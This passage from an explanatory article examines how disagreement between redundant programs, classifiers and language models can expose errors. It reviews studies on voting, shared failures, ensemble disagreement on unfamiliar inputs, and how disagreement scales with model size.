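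Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that are hard or ambiguous. The circle mistake involved a hard part rather than an ambiguous one, since the geometry has one right answer. The specification was ambiguous about angles. It allows two ways of comparing an angle with a limit, which agree in exact arithmetic but can differ once the program rounds. Some programs from a Gemini model used a different method from the reference program and failed when the angle was very close to the limit. Arguably, these weren't errors, and an alarm that flagged them would have revealed a gap in the specification.

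### Voting failures and silent errors

Ron and colleagues also took majority votes in all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a triple, and 11,844 of the triples never failed. In 10,296 of those 11,844, at least two members were among the 27 programs that never failed on their own, so the vote couldn't fail.

| Per million test cases | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
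|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures, one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures, three-program vote | about 40 | 131 |
| Cases on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Same, expected under independence | 127 | 115 |

Voting cut the students' failures to about a seventeenth but the agents' only to a third, even though the agents' programs were better on average. The difference comes from how many programs failed on the same case, which the number of coincident cases doesn't show. Among the students, at most eight of 27 programs failed on any one case. The agents' published counts are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs all failing on the same 419 cases. In any triple with two or more of those 18, the wrong answer would win the vote on those cases. There are 5,406 such triples, and 5,452 triples failed at least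 once.

An alarm on disagreement would have done much better than the vote. In 4,590 of the 5,406 triples, the third program was right on the 419 cases, so the outputs differed and a person could have checked them. Only the 816 triples made up entirely of programs from the group, under 5% of all triples, could have been wrong without raising the alarm, while the vote failed at least once in 32%. The alarm is weaker with only two programs. When one randomly chosen agent-written program was wrong, a second was also wrong about 15% of the time, compared with 2% for the students' programs.

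Both experiments reject independence. Whether redundancy is worth having is a separate question, and on average it reduced failures in both.

### Two measures of the gain

Two studies from July 2026 covered a wider range of tasks. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and ran the rest on about 30 more tests per problem. They counted a program or a voting group as reliable on a problem only if it passed every test.

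The study's main measure is the gain in reliability from voting, as a share of the gain expected if programs failed independently. For example, single programs might be reliable on 88% of problems and a vote on 91%, when independent failures would have let the vote reach 95%. The share is then three points out of seven, or 0.43. In the study, groups of three achieved a share of 0.43 and groups of five 0.44, so the extra programs barely raised it. Groups from a single model achieved only 0.27 and 0.24, respectively. Mixing models helped far more than mixing languages, and rewording the prompt made hardly any difference.

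No combination of models beat the best single model. Programs from GPT-OSS alone were reliable on 98% of the problems, and the best pair of models reached 97%. Nogueira and colleagues therefore advise testing the strongest single model before paying for several. This is sensible for someone who only wants correct answers, but a single program gives no sign of which of its answers are wrong. The study also left out the largest models, so its exact figures may not hold for stronger ones.

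In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) used only three problems but many more programs. They compared tens of thousands of programs written by 14 language models with thousands that people had submitted to a programming website before such models were common. They studied programs in pairs and counted a pair as failing only if both programs failed. This arrangement is closer to a two-module alarm on a yes-or-no question than a majority vote is.

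They divide the failure rate of a single program by the rate at which both programs in a pair fail together. If each program fails on one case in 10,000, two independent programs would fail together on one in 100 million, so the ratio would be 10,000. On one problem, at that failure rate, the ratio was 168 for pairs of human-written programs, 3,345 for pairs of model-written programs, and 6,342 for pairs with one human-written and one model-written program.

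The two studies' results are hard to compare because how good a pair looks depends on the measure. A ratio of 168 is less than 2% of the ideal ratio, but it also means that the pair eliminates 99.4% of a single program's failures, while an independent pair would eliminate 99.99%. Almeida and colleagues give no overall share of the ideal gain to compare with Nogueira and colleagues' 0.43.

The largest ratios can also be misleading. To study low failure rates, Almeida and colleagues removed the worst programs until the average was low enough, which left mostly perfect programs and a few faulty ones. A single remaining fault can then dominate the result. In one comparison, pairing human-written programs with programs from smaller models produced a ratio of 2.9 million, which the researchers call deceptive because the pair's reliability came almost entirely from the human program.

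Still, there is direct evidence that different cases are hard for people and for models. The same problem takes two whole numbers as the ends of a range. About 43% of human programs failed on each of 3,725 of the 5,000 test cases, compared with only about 2.5% of programs from commercial models. The first number is larger than the second in exactly 3,725 test cases, which suggests that many people forgot that the range could come in reverse order. On another of the three problems, however, the models' programs failed on nearly every case and human programs did much better, possibly because the models got the output format wrong.

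### Checks inside the program

Besides comparing final outputs, programmers can detect errors by writing self-checks, which test whether a program's intermediate results make sense, for example whether a distance is negative. Leveson, Cha, Knight and Shimeall (1990) compared the two methods in *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection*. They hired 24 graduate students to write self-checks for existing versions of the missile-interceptor program, first from the specification alone and then with access to the code.

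The self-checks exposed faults that voting among 28 versions on a million inputs had missed. The researchers attributed this to the checks' ability to examine a program's internal state, since voting compares only final results. But the students differed greatly in how well they wrote checks. Some checks were in the wrong place and so missed errors, and many others reported errors that didn't exist. Checks based on the specification alone did worse than those that also drew on the code.

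This comparison is more relevant to alarms than the voting results are, because it shows which method detects errors rather than which produces the right answer. It suggests using both methods. Comparing the modules' intermediate results might offer the same benefit as self-checks, but the modules would then have to compute the same intermediate quantities. The UCLA study compared intermediate results, and its researchers acknowledged that the comparison points limited how far the programs could differ.

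### Random tests and unfamiliar situations

Knight and Leveson equate their million cases with about 20 years of service, assuming that the radar detects something unusual every ten minutes. However, the specification covers these kinds of unusual events, and the measured failure rates hold only for the test generator's mix of inputs.

Ron and colleagues drew their inputs uniformly at random, and the circle mistake made programs fail together on only about 400 cases in a million. But an object on a nearly straight path leaves echoes that lie almost in a line, and the circle through three such points is much larger than the smallest circle around them. Randomly scattered points seldom line up like that, so the same mistake might cause shared failures far more often in service.

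Programs' failures may also be more dependent when inputs are rarer. Nogueira and colleagues tested edge cases separately, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, and found that failures coincided even more strongly there than on ordinary inputs. About 1,200 acceptance tests had not exposed the faults remaining in Cai and colleagues' programs, which appeared only under special combinations of sensor failures.

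An unfamiliar situation, unlike an edge case, may have no correct answer under the specification. If an object behaved in a way that nobody had considered when writing the missile-defence specification, all 27 programs could follow the specification perfectly and be wrong about the object, and the gold program would be wrong too.

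## How many errors does disagreement expose?

Knight and Leveson could count failures because they had a gold program that supplied the right answers. Officers at a working radar station have no such program, so they can only see whether the modules agree. If the modules disagree, the officers know that at least one is wrong, but modules that agree could all have made the same error.

### What disagreement proves

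If a question has exactly one right answer and two modules answer it differently, at least one of them is wrong. Every disagreement therefore accounts for at least one error, and the disagreement rate *d* can't exceed the sum of the two error rates:

*d* ≤ *e*_A + *e*_B.

Suppose two of the station's modules disagree on 80 of 1,000 tracks. Together they must have made at least 80 errors, so one of them made at least 40. The officers can work this out without knowing the right answer for any track.

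The other 920 tracks offer no such guarantee. The modules could be right about all of them or wrong about all of them, and their outputs would look the same. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, puts the asymmetry this way: if two experts disagree on a test, they can't both have a perfect score, but if they agree completely, no pair of scores is ruled out. For yes-or-no outputs, the exact relation is

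*d* = *e*_A + *e*_B − 2*b*,

where *b* is the rate at which both modules fail. Two modules that each fail on 5.9% of tracks could disagree on 11.8% of tracks or on none, depending on how much their failures overlap.

The guarantee is still useful for checking whether modules meet a required standard. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) applies this kind of logic to language models that grade the work of other models. In a simple case, two judges are each required to be right at least 90% of the time, and they disagree on 30 of 100 answers. One of them must have made at least 15 errors, so at least one is below standard. An alarm based on this reasoning is never false, but it doesn't show which judge failed, and two judges who make the same mistakes never set it off. It also requires that there be only one correct grade for each answer, unlike the railway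 example, where stopping either train was safe.

What matters most to the station is the share of a module's errors that the other module exposes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, define this for the more accurate of two modules as

*C* = 1 − *b* / min(*e*_A, *e*_B).

If the two modules have error rates of 10% and 5%, *b* can be anything from zero to 5%. If the errors were independent, *b* would be 0.5%, and disagreement would expose 90% of the better module's errors. If the worse module shared all of those errors, disagreement would expose none of them.

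Gorbett and colleagues measured *C* on false claims from five datasets by pairing 15 language models. They used a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true claims from false ones, to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. On average, disagreement exposed only 39% or 43% of the better probe's errors, depending on the type of probe.

Asking models each question in two opposite forms can expose some of the errors they share. For example, a model that accepts both the claim that 61 is less than 72 and the claim that it is greater must be wrong about one of them. If two models accept both claims, they share an error. But if both models accept only the false claim, their answers are consistent, and no one can tell from the outputs alone that they are wrong. Gorbett and colleagues prove that, without labels or further assumptions, shared contradictions are the only shared errors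 anyone can be sure of. In their tests, these made up between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' direct answers, depending on the dataset, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes.

### Spread and error in numerical outputs

Numerical outputs have a similar one-way guarantee, which follows from an identity in Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*. If modules estimate a true value *y*, and *V̄* is the average of their estimates *V*ᵢ, then

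(*V̄* − *y*)² = average of (*V*ᵢ − *y*)² − average of (*V*ᵢ − *V̄*)².

The squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the modules minus their spread. Each module's error is its difference from the average plus the average's difference from the truth. Squaring this sum produces a cross term, which averages to zero over the modules because their differences from the average add up to zero.

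Suppose three modules estimate that an aircraft will reach the coast in 10, 12 and 17 minutes. Their average is 13 and their spread is (9 + 1 + 16)/3 = 8.67. If the aircraft takes 14 minutes, the modules' squared errors are 16, 4 and 9, which average 9.67, and the identity gives 1 = 9.67 − 8.67. If it takes 24 minutes, the squared errors are 196, 144 and 49, which average 129.67, and the identity gives 121 = 129.67 − 8.67. The average estimate is off by 11 minutes rather than one, but the spread is the same, so an alarm based on spread would respond the same way in both cases.

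Since the left side of the identity can't be negative, the modules' average squared error is at least as large as their spread. A spread of 8.67 means that the modules' typical (root-mean-square) error is at least 2.9 minutes. Krogh and Vedelsby note that a low spread need not mean a low error. A high spread doesn't show that the average is wrong, either. If the aircraft took 13 minutes, the average would be exactly right despite the same spread.

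The minus sign is also why people who combine forecasts welcome disagreement. For a given level of individual accuracy, more spread makes the average more accurate. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies the identity this way to teams of AI forecasters, and notes that other researchers have extended it from squared error to other scoring rules.

In river forecasting, errors can be much larger than the spread among forecasts suggests. Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, trained ten neural networks of the same design on the same records from 269 river basins in western Canada, varying only the random starting points and the order of the data. They then divided the typical size of the forecast errors by the spread, correcting for the small number of networks, so that a ratio of 1 would mean the spread was about the right size. The ratio was 2.1 at ordinary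 flows and 18 at flows above the highest in the training record.

Part of that increase may come from how the researchers selected the days. Picking days when a river ran unusually high favors days when the forecast was too low, and river gauges are less reliable at extreme flows. But when Gallant and Wilson sorted the days by predicted flow instead, the ratio still doubled, from 2.1 to 4.3 in the top tenth. They point out that errors shared by all the networks, such as those from faulty weather data, don't show up in the spread.

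The spread still ranked days well by the size of the error, although the predicted flow alone ranked them almost as well. An alarm that sends the most disputed forecasts to a person could therefore work. However, a forecaster who treated the spread as a margin of error would be far too confident during a flood.

### Two image classifiers and a reviewer

*Arguing Machines*, by Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT, was an early direct test of the whole design: a primary system, a second system trained for the same task, and a person who decides when the two disagree. The first of its two experiments used two well-known image classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Each had to name the main object in each of 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images.

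The two networks gave different top answers on 11,645 images, or 23.3%. ResNet's error rate on its own was 25.2%. Combining the two networks' predictions reduced this only to 24.4%, but sending the disputed images to a reviewer reduced it to 10.7%. Reviewing the same number of images at random would have reduced it to 19.3%. ResNet was wrong on 62.4% of the disputed images (precision), and these accounted for 57.6% of all its errors (recall).

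The published rates are enough to work out roughly what happened on all 50,000 images:

| Outcome | Images | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 33,000 | No |
| Only ResNet right | 4,400 | Yes |
| Only VGG right | 2,500 | Yes |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 4,750 | Yes |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 5,350 | No |

The last row is the 10.7% that remained after review. These are all silent errors, so no reviewer would have seen them, however skilled.

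Both networks were wrong on about 20% of the images, compared with the 7% expected if their errors were independent. The disagreement alarm still caught almost half of these shared errors, because when there are many possible labels, two networks can both be wrong and still give different answers. Neither network was right in about 40% of the disagreements, which helps explain why combining their predictions helped so little.

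*Arguing Machines* also reports an easier version of the task, in which a network counts as right if the correct label is among its top five. Review reduced ResNet's error rate from 8.0% to 2.8%, and recall rose to 64.6%, but precision fell to 22.2%. The alarm still compared only each network's first choice, so it could go off when both networks had the correct label in their top five but ranked different labels first.

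No one reviewed the images. The researchers assumed that a reviewer would always be right, which is generous for images that two good classifiers label differently. If reviewers mislabelled a tenth of these images, the final error rate would be 13.0% instead of 10.7%. They would also have to review almost a quarter of all images, which is more than many organisations could afford.

### Five models that check a brain-scan detector

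In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) tested much the same design with more modules. They trained five models to check a commercial program for detecting bleeding in the brain on CT scans. They had no access to the program's internal workings, so they compared only its yes-or-no outputs with those of the five models.

The program was right on 2,327 of 2,919 scans and wrong on 592. At least one of the five models disagreed with it on 454 of the scans it got wrong and 848 of those it got right. If any disagreement counts as an alarm, recall is 77% and precision is 35%. Recall is higher than in the ImageNet experiment, but the alarm flags 45% of the scans, and reviewing that many at random would find about 45% of the errors.

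On the other 138 errors, all five models agreed with the program. Most of these scans showed either extremely faint bleeding or something that looked very much like bleeding. Scans that resembled bleeding less closely, such as those showing a calcium deposit or a tumour, tended to split the models. This fits the earlier model of difficulty, in which disagreement is most common on ambiguous cases and rare on cases that nearly every module gets wrong.

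A disagreement alarm can be worth having for one output of a module and not for the other. Fang and colleagues marked a "bleeding" result as doubtful if at least three of the five models disagreed with it, and a "no bleeding" result only if all five did. They estimated that, among patients of whom only 5% have a bleed, correcting the doubtful "bleeding" results would improve accuracy by 38% in relative terms, with a false-alarm rate of 0.14%. For "no bleeding" results, which are nearly always right in such a group, the gain would be 0.41% and the false-alarm rate 1.4%.

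### Tesla's Autopilot against a second network

The other experiment in *Arguing Machines* compared steering angles. The primary system was the first generation of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software. The second was a neural network that computed a steering angle from a forward-facing camera's video.

To measure disagreement, the researchers limited both angles to 10 degrees either way and rescaled them to run from −1 to 1. They then added up the differences over the 30 frames in one second of video. The alarm sounded when the sum exceeded 10, equivalent to an average difference of about 3.3 degrees.

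The researchers had records of 6,500 disengagements, in which the driver took over or Autopilot handed back control. They counted every disengagement as a situation that a person could handle better, and tested whether the alarm could distinguish driving near a disengagement (from five seconds before to one second after) from other driving. They drew test samples evenly from the two groups. At the threshold of 10, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate averaged 9.6%, which gives the paper's headline figure of 90.4% accuracy.

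The abstract describes this figure as the share of challenging disengagements that the system predicted, but the paper's method measures accuracy on a balanced sample. The paper plots misses against false alarms but doesn't state the false-alarm rate at this threshold. The two rates average 9.6%, so the false-alarm rate could be as high as 19.2%.

The false-alarm rate matters because disengagements are rare. The study covered 420 hours of driving, and if all 6,500 disengagements happened in those hours, the periods around them made up only 2.6% of the driving time. With a false-alarm rate of 9.6%, the driver would get more than five minutes of false warnings per hour, and only about a fifth of the total warning time would be near a disengagement.

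Two features of the experiment make its result harder to interpret. The test periods include the second after a disengagement, when the driver may already be steering, so some of the measured disagreement could be between the network and the driver. The network also learned to steer from recordings of Autopilot's driving. If Autopilot regularly handled some kind of road badly, the network could have learned the same mistake, and the two would then agree.

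### Choosing modules that expose more errors

A designer can estimate in advance how many errors a set of modules will expose. Nagao and Machida did this for object detectors in a driving simulator, using two measures called coverage and certainty. Coverage is the share of cases in which at least one module is right, and certainty is the share in which all of them are right.

Coverage and certainty are calculated over objects rather than whole images. Suppose a photograph contains a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both detectors find the person, one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. Coverage is then two thirds and certainty is one third. If whole images were counted instead, both would be zero, because neither detector got everything right. Reporting an object that isn't there also counts as an error.

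An alarm can help only with the objects on which some modules are right and others wrong. For some of the combinations that Nagao and Machida tested, the shares are:

| Modules | All right | Some right, some wrong | All wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, five cameras | 68.7% | 21.6% | 9.7% |
| Two models, one camera | 72.5% | 17.9% | 9.6% |
| Five models, one camera | 62.8% | 32.8% | 4.4% |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, one camera | 76.8% | 8.7% | 14.5% |
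| FCOS and SSD, one camera | 67.8% | 25.1% | 7.1% |

Adding a second model reduced shared failures about as much as adding four cameras did, and it produced fewer disagreements to review. The cameras were all within 60 centimetres of the centre of the car, so they had similar views, and the same model processed all their images. Cameras that are further apart or of different kinds might do better.

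The choice of models mattered even more. Disagreement between YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, two versions of the same detector, exposed only 37% of the objects on which at least one of them was wrong. For FCOS and SSD, which have different designs, the figure was 78%. This pair had the highest coverage even though SSD was the least accurate of the five models that the researchers first tested individually, so a designer who picked the two most accurate models would have missed it.

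Nagao and Machida recommend adding a third model that has low certainty when paired with each of the first two. In their example, this rule favored a model that raised coverage from 92.9% to 94.7%, while an alternative raised it to 94.1%. The advantage is small, and the rule can also favor an inaccurate model, because inaccuracy lowers certainty too. Such a model would trigger many alarms about objects that the other two had identified correctly.

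## Does disagreement rise when an input is unfamiliar?

Disagreement usually rises when an input is unfamiliar. To test this, researchers mix ordinary inputs with a kind that the modules never saw in training and check which ones get higher disagreement. But a single module's uncertainty also rises on unfamiliar inputs. It takes much less computation to measure, and in some tests it gives the better alarm.

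### Copies with different random starts

Most of the evidence comes from deep ensembles, which are sets of neural networks with the same design and training data but different random starts. A network's outputs depend on its weights, often millions of adjustable numbers. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them to fit the examples. Many sets of weights fit about equally well, and the one training reaches depends on the starting weights and the order of the examples.

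In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed training five networks on all the data and averaging their probabilities as an easy way to measure uncertainty. Training each network on a random resample of the data would make the networks differ more, but a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and networks trained on resamples did worse in the paper's experiments.

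The members of a deep ensemble should disagree on inputs unlike the training data because the data don't determine the answer there. The four learners in the guessing game split over 0.40 for the same reason. If the station trained five copies of its classifier on airliners and fighters, each copy's score for a balloon would depend partly on its random start. As in the game, shared assumptions could also lead all five copies to the same wrong answer.

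Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and then tested it on letters. The averaged prediction was nearly certain for most digits and much less certain for letters, and the gap grew as they added networks. The members agreed most about the letter I, because they had only shape to distinguish it from a digit and it looks like a 1.

This test mainly measured the uncertainty of the averaged prediction. That uncertainty can rise because the members disagree or because each member's own prediction is uncertain, so the result doesn't establish that disagreement caused the increase.

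### Unsure members and disagreeing members

The entropy-based measure of disagreement from the air-defence example makes it possible to separate the two. Rearranged, its definition is

H(*p̄*) = *A* + *D*,

where *p̄* is the averaged forecast, *A* is the average entropy of the members' own forecasts, and *D* is their disagreement. Machine-learning papers usually take natural logarithms, which give entropy in nats instead of bits (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

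If every member gives a track a 50% chance of being a threat, the averaged forecast has an entropy of 0.693 nats and *D* is zero, as in the earlier example. If half the members instead give it a 99% chance and the other half give it 1%, the averaged forecast and its entropy are the same, but each member's entropy is only 0.056 nats, so *D* is about 0.64 nats.

Researchers often interpret *A* as randomness in the outcome itself, like a fair coin toss, and *D* as missing knowledge that more data could supply. On that interpretation, an unfamiliar input should raise *D* in particular. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026) applies the same split to differently built detectors but interprets *D* more cautiously, as only disagreement between detectors.

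*D* may stay low if an unfamiliar input makes every member uncertain, because a large *D* requires members that are confident of different answers. With two possible labels, the total can't exceed 0.693 nats, so *D* can't exceed 0.693 − *A*. If half the members give one label a probability of 70% and the other half give it 30%, their top labels split evenly, but each member's entropy is 0.611 nats and *D* is only 0.08.

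### Tests on unfamiliar images

Xia and Bouganis (2022) found roughly this when they tried disagreement as an alarm on photographs in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained five copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet categories. They tested the ensemble on nine sets of images from outside those categories, ranging from similar everyday objects to microscope images of bowel tissue and random noise.

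For each score, they set the threshold low enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar images and counted the familiar images that it flagged by mistake. An alarm that scored images at random would flag 95% of those. The averages over the nine sets were:

| Score | False alarms |
|---|---|
| Disagreement among five networks | 78.8% |
| Entropy of one network | 62.1% |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 58.0% |
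| Average entropy of the five networks | 57.5% |
| Energy score of one network | 47.7% |
| Energy score averaged over five networks | 43.4% |

Disagreement did worse than a single network's entropy, even though it takes five times the computation. On nature photographs from the iNaturalist collection, disagreement was close to useless, with a false alarm rate of 90%, compared with 59% for a single network's entropy. The energy score did best. It uses a network's raw outputs for the categories, before they are turned into probabilities, and is high when all the outputs are low.

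Xia and Bouganis use the same split to explain why *D* did poorly. The unfamiliar images mostly made each network unsure. This raised *A*, so *A* separated them well from familiar images, but it left little room for confident disagreement. At a given level of *A*, *D* was about the same for familiar and unfamiliar images on most of the sets.

The ranking reversed on ImageNet-O, where disagreement was the best of all the scores. The set's makers selected unfamiliar images that a trained network had labelled confidently, so it is hard on entropy by design. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the members were each confident on these images too, so they could disagree strongly. Still, the result shows that a disagreement alarm is useful for inputs on which the modules confidently give different answers. The station's second alarm, for low confidence, would cover many of the other unfamiliar inputs.

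Ensembles improved every other score in the table. Xia and Bouganis explain that each network's entropy is a rough detector of unfamiliar images, and that averaging the five detectors helps because they make different mistakes. This explanation doesn't involve disagreement about labels.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested milder changes. They kept the same categories but used images that other people had collected, or added effects such as blur and fog. Their ensembles covered ten network designs on CIFAR-10, a data set of small images, and three on ImageNet. Disagreement was higher on the changed images, as the usual account predicts.

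But when Abe and colleagues compared images on which the ensemble's networks were equally unsure on average, disagreement was nearly identical for original and changed images. The remaining differences were at most a few percentage points or not statistically significant. Disagreement had risen because more of the changed images made each network unsure, so it added almost no information about the change beyond the networks' own uncertainty. An exact statistical calculation on a simpler problem did show the expected extra rise, so the principle seems sound, but random-start ensembles seem to approximate that calculation poorly.

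Ensembles do better in more recent image tests. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared many methods using ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. A deep ensemble clearly beat a single network on images very unlike the training data, taken from iNaturalist and a collection of textures. Their score, like *D*, was meant to isolate missing knowledge. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) also found that a deep ensemble was best at separating CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers, though in a much smaller test.

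It isn't clear why the result for iNaturalist changed. Hofman and colleagues report a different statistic, but disagreement also lost on that statistic in Xia and Bouganis's results. The two studies also differed in their training data and methods. A station could hardly rely on either result without testing its own modules on its own unfamiliar tracks. Hofman and colleagues also found that a single network was highly competitive at picking out its own likely errors on ordinary images, so an ensemble may be worth the extra computation for detecting unfamiliar inputs but not for detecting errors.

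### Why larger models might stop disagreeing

These tests used networks that are small by current standards. Kirsch (2024) argues in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* that disagreement shrinks as models grow, starting with a case where this is certain to happen.

Suppose the station has ten teams, and each team trains many networks and reports only their average. For a balloon, each network is equally likely to return 0.99 or 0.01. If each team trains one network, the teams' reports disagree by about 0.64 nats on average, apart from the effect of having only ten teams. If each team trains 100 networks, every report is near 0.5, typically within 0.05, and the disagreement between teams falls to about 0.005 nats. It approaches zero as the teams grow. The networks disagree as much as before, but each team averages most of that disagreement away before reporting, so comparing the ten reports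 doesn't reveal it.

Kirsch hypothesizes that a large network resembles one of these teams. A wide network combines the outputs of many internal units, which may act like averaging many small networks. An ensemble of large networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles, and its members' outputs would converge. Theory offers some support, since under certain conditions infinitely wide networks of the same design end up with identical outputs regardless of their starting weights.

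The experiments fit the hypothesis but don't prove it. Kirsch divided 24 image classifiers into groups, averaged each group's predictions and compared the groups. Larger groups disagreed less on unfamiliar images, and their disagreement was slightly worse at detecting those images. Kirsch also trained ensembles of ten networks on handwritten digits and varied the networks' width. Wider networks disagreed less about both digits and pictures of clothing, which were not in their training data, but their disagreement separated the clothing from the digits slightly better.

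That last result is possible because separation depends only on which images score higher. If disagreement falls from 0.02 to 0.002 on digits and from 0.2 to 0.05 on clothing, the two groups are just as easy to tell apart. But a fixed threshold of 0.1 would have caught the clothing before and would miss it now. Operators who replaced a station's modules with larger ones would need to choose a new threshold, or they might mistake the lack of a warning for safety.

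Kirsch then looked for the missing disagreement inside a single wide network. Kirsch extracted ten smaller networks by switching off different parts of it, and these disagreed almost as much as ten networks trained separately. But they were worse than the original network's entropy at detecting unfamiliar images. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, still lists as an open question whether anyone can counteract the collapse in large models without the computation that full ensembles require.

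### Less disagreement, but a larger share of the error

In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) measured how fast disagreement falls. They compared public language models of many sizes and small models of their own. Some models differed only in their random start, while others came from successive releases, such as Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. They tested the public models on web text from August 2026, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training.

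A language model predicts the next piece of text, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. Some of this loss is unavoidable, since even a perfect model couldn't know exactly how a sentence will continue. The rest is reducible error. Pooling several models' predictions removes part of it, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call that part the spread:

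average reducible error = spread + reducible error of the pooled prediction.

They prefer a pooling rule that averages the logarithms of the probabilities. Under this rule, the spread depends only on how far the models' predictions differ, so an alarm could compute it for a given text without knowing what comes next, as it would have to. The other term is the error that remains after pooling because the models share it. Disagreement can't reveal this shared error, just as the spread of the three arrival-time estimates for an aircraft didn't show how wrong their average was.

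Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that the spread falls as a power of the number of weights *N*:

spread ∝ *N*^(−γ), with γ between about 0.08 and 0.20.

A model ten times as large therefore has 17% to 37% less spread. This agrees with Kirsch about the direction, but the decline is too slow to call a collapse, at least over the sizes tested.

The shared error fell faster. For the Qwen models, the exponent was 0.118 for the spread and 0.276 for the shared error. Suppose that a small model has 100 units of reducible error, of which 20 are spread. (The starting figures are invented, but the rates are the measured ones.)

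| Model size | Spread | Shared error | Spread as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| 10× | 15 | 42 | 26% |
| 100× | 12 | 22 | 34% |

The two findings are compatible. Kirsch finds that the amount of disagreement shrinks as models get larger, which leaves an alarm less to detect. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues find that disagreement makes up a growing share of the reducible error, because the errors the models have in common shrink even faster.

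The share's growth is less certain than the spread's decline, because calculating the share requires an estimate of the unavoidable loss, which nobody knows exactly for ordinary text. Under some estimates that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues consider plausible, the share grows only slightly. The law for the spread doesn't depend on that estimate.

They also compared spread with entropy on individual passages. Among the larger public models, spread better indicated where a model's reducible error was high, which is more encouraging than the 2022 image results. However, they used a bigger model as a stand-in for the truth, and in some cases it came from the same family, so an error shared by the whole family would not have been counted.

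Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found a higher spread on specialised material (chess games, music notation, chemical formulas and formal proofs) than on web text, sometimes several times as high. They reported averages over whole collections, but not how many false alarms a threshold would give. The spread was also higher wherever the next piece of text was hard to predict. As with the images that Abe and colleagues studied, part of the rise may reflect difficulty that would also show up in a single model's entropy.

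Companies rarely train several large models from scratch, so it matters how much training the models being compared can share. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained a model part of the way, then copied it and trained each copy on the same remaining data in a different order. Copies that separate halfway through training have about 63% less spread than fully separate models. For copies that separate with only a tenth of the training left, the fitted formula predicts 82% less. Copies that differed only in small add-on adapters, a common way of customising a language model, had two to four times less spread again. An alarm that compares several customised versions of one model would therefore give a much weaker signal than one that compares models trained separately.

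### Does varying more than the random start help?

The members of a deep ensemble share the same training data and network design. *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (2026) points out that a flaw in the design affects every member in a similar way, so the ensemble can't reliably reveal it. The obvious remedy is to vary both the data and the design across members.

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured how much disagreement comes from the training data. They made up to 25 versions of a training set by giving the examples random weights, and trained a deep ensemble on each version. Differences within an ensemble come from the random start, while differences between the ensembles' averages come from the data. Disagreement from the data was 11% as large as disagreement from the random start for CIFAR-10, 30% for ImageNet, 37% for news articles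 and 66% for a set of skin lesion pictures with only 900 training images.

This suggests that random starts produce most of the disagreement that one data set can give, especially a large one. But reweighting examples adds little variety. The station could not add a balloon to its training data by reweighting its tracks. Another country's tracks might include several balloons, but the experiment did not test classifiers trained on data from different sources.

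In *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* (2026), resampling still made an ensemble's members diverge more than three other methods did. This is consistent with Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' earlier finding that resampling made predictions worse, because members can differ more and also be less accurate. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found the same tradeoff with a training penalty that pushed models apart, which raised the spread largely by making each model worse.

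There is also some evidence in favour of varying the design:

- *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) attached several small prediction networks to one model. Five with different settings gave a better signal of the model's confusion than fifteen with identical settings.
- *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) found that slightly varied designs reduced the average error in predicted vehicle positions by 11% compared with identical designs, and improved the uncertainty estimates. The varied networks also differed in capacity, which could account for some of the gain.
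- In *Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models* (2025), disagreement among models with different designs closely tracked their errors in predicting the forces on atoms, across a variety of data sets.

Abe and colleagues got a less favourable result with ensembles of four networks, drawn from pools of 137 for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet. Each ensemble combined networks of similar accuracy with a mix of designs. On changed images, these ensembles did no better than expected of a single network with the same accuracy on the original images.

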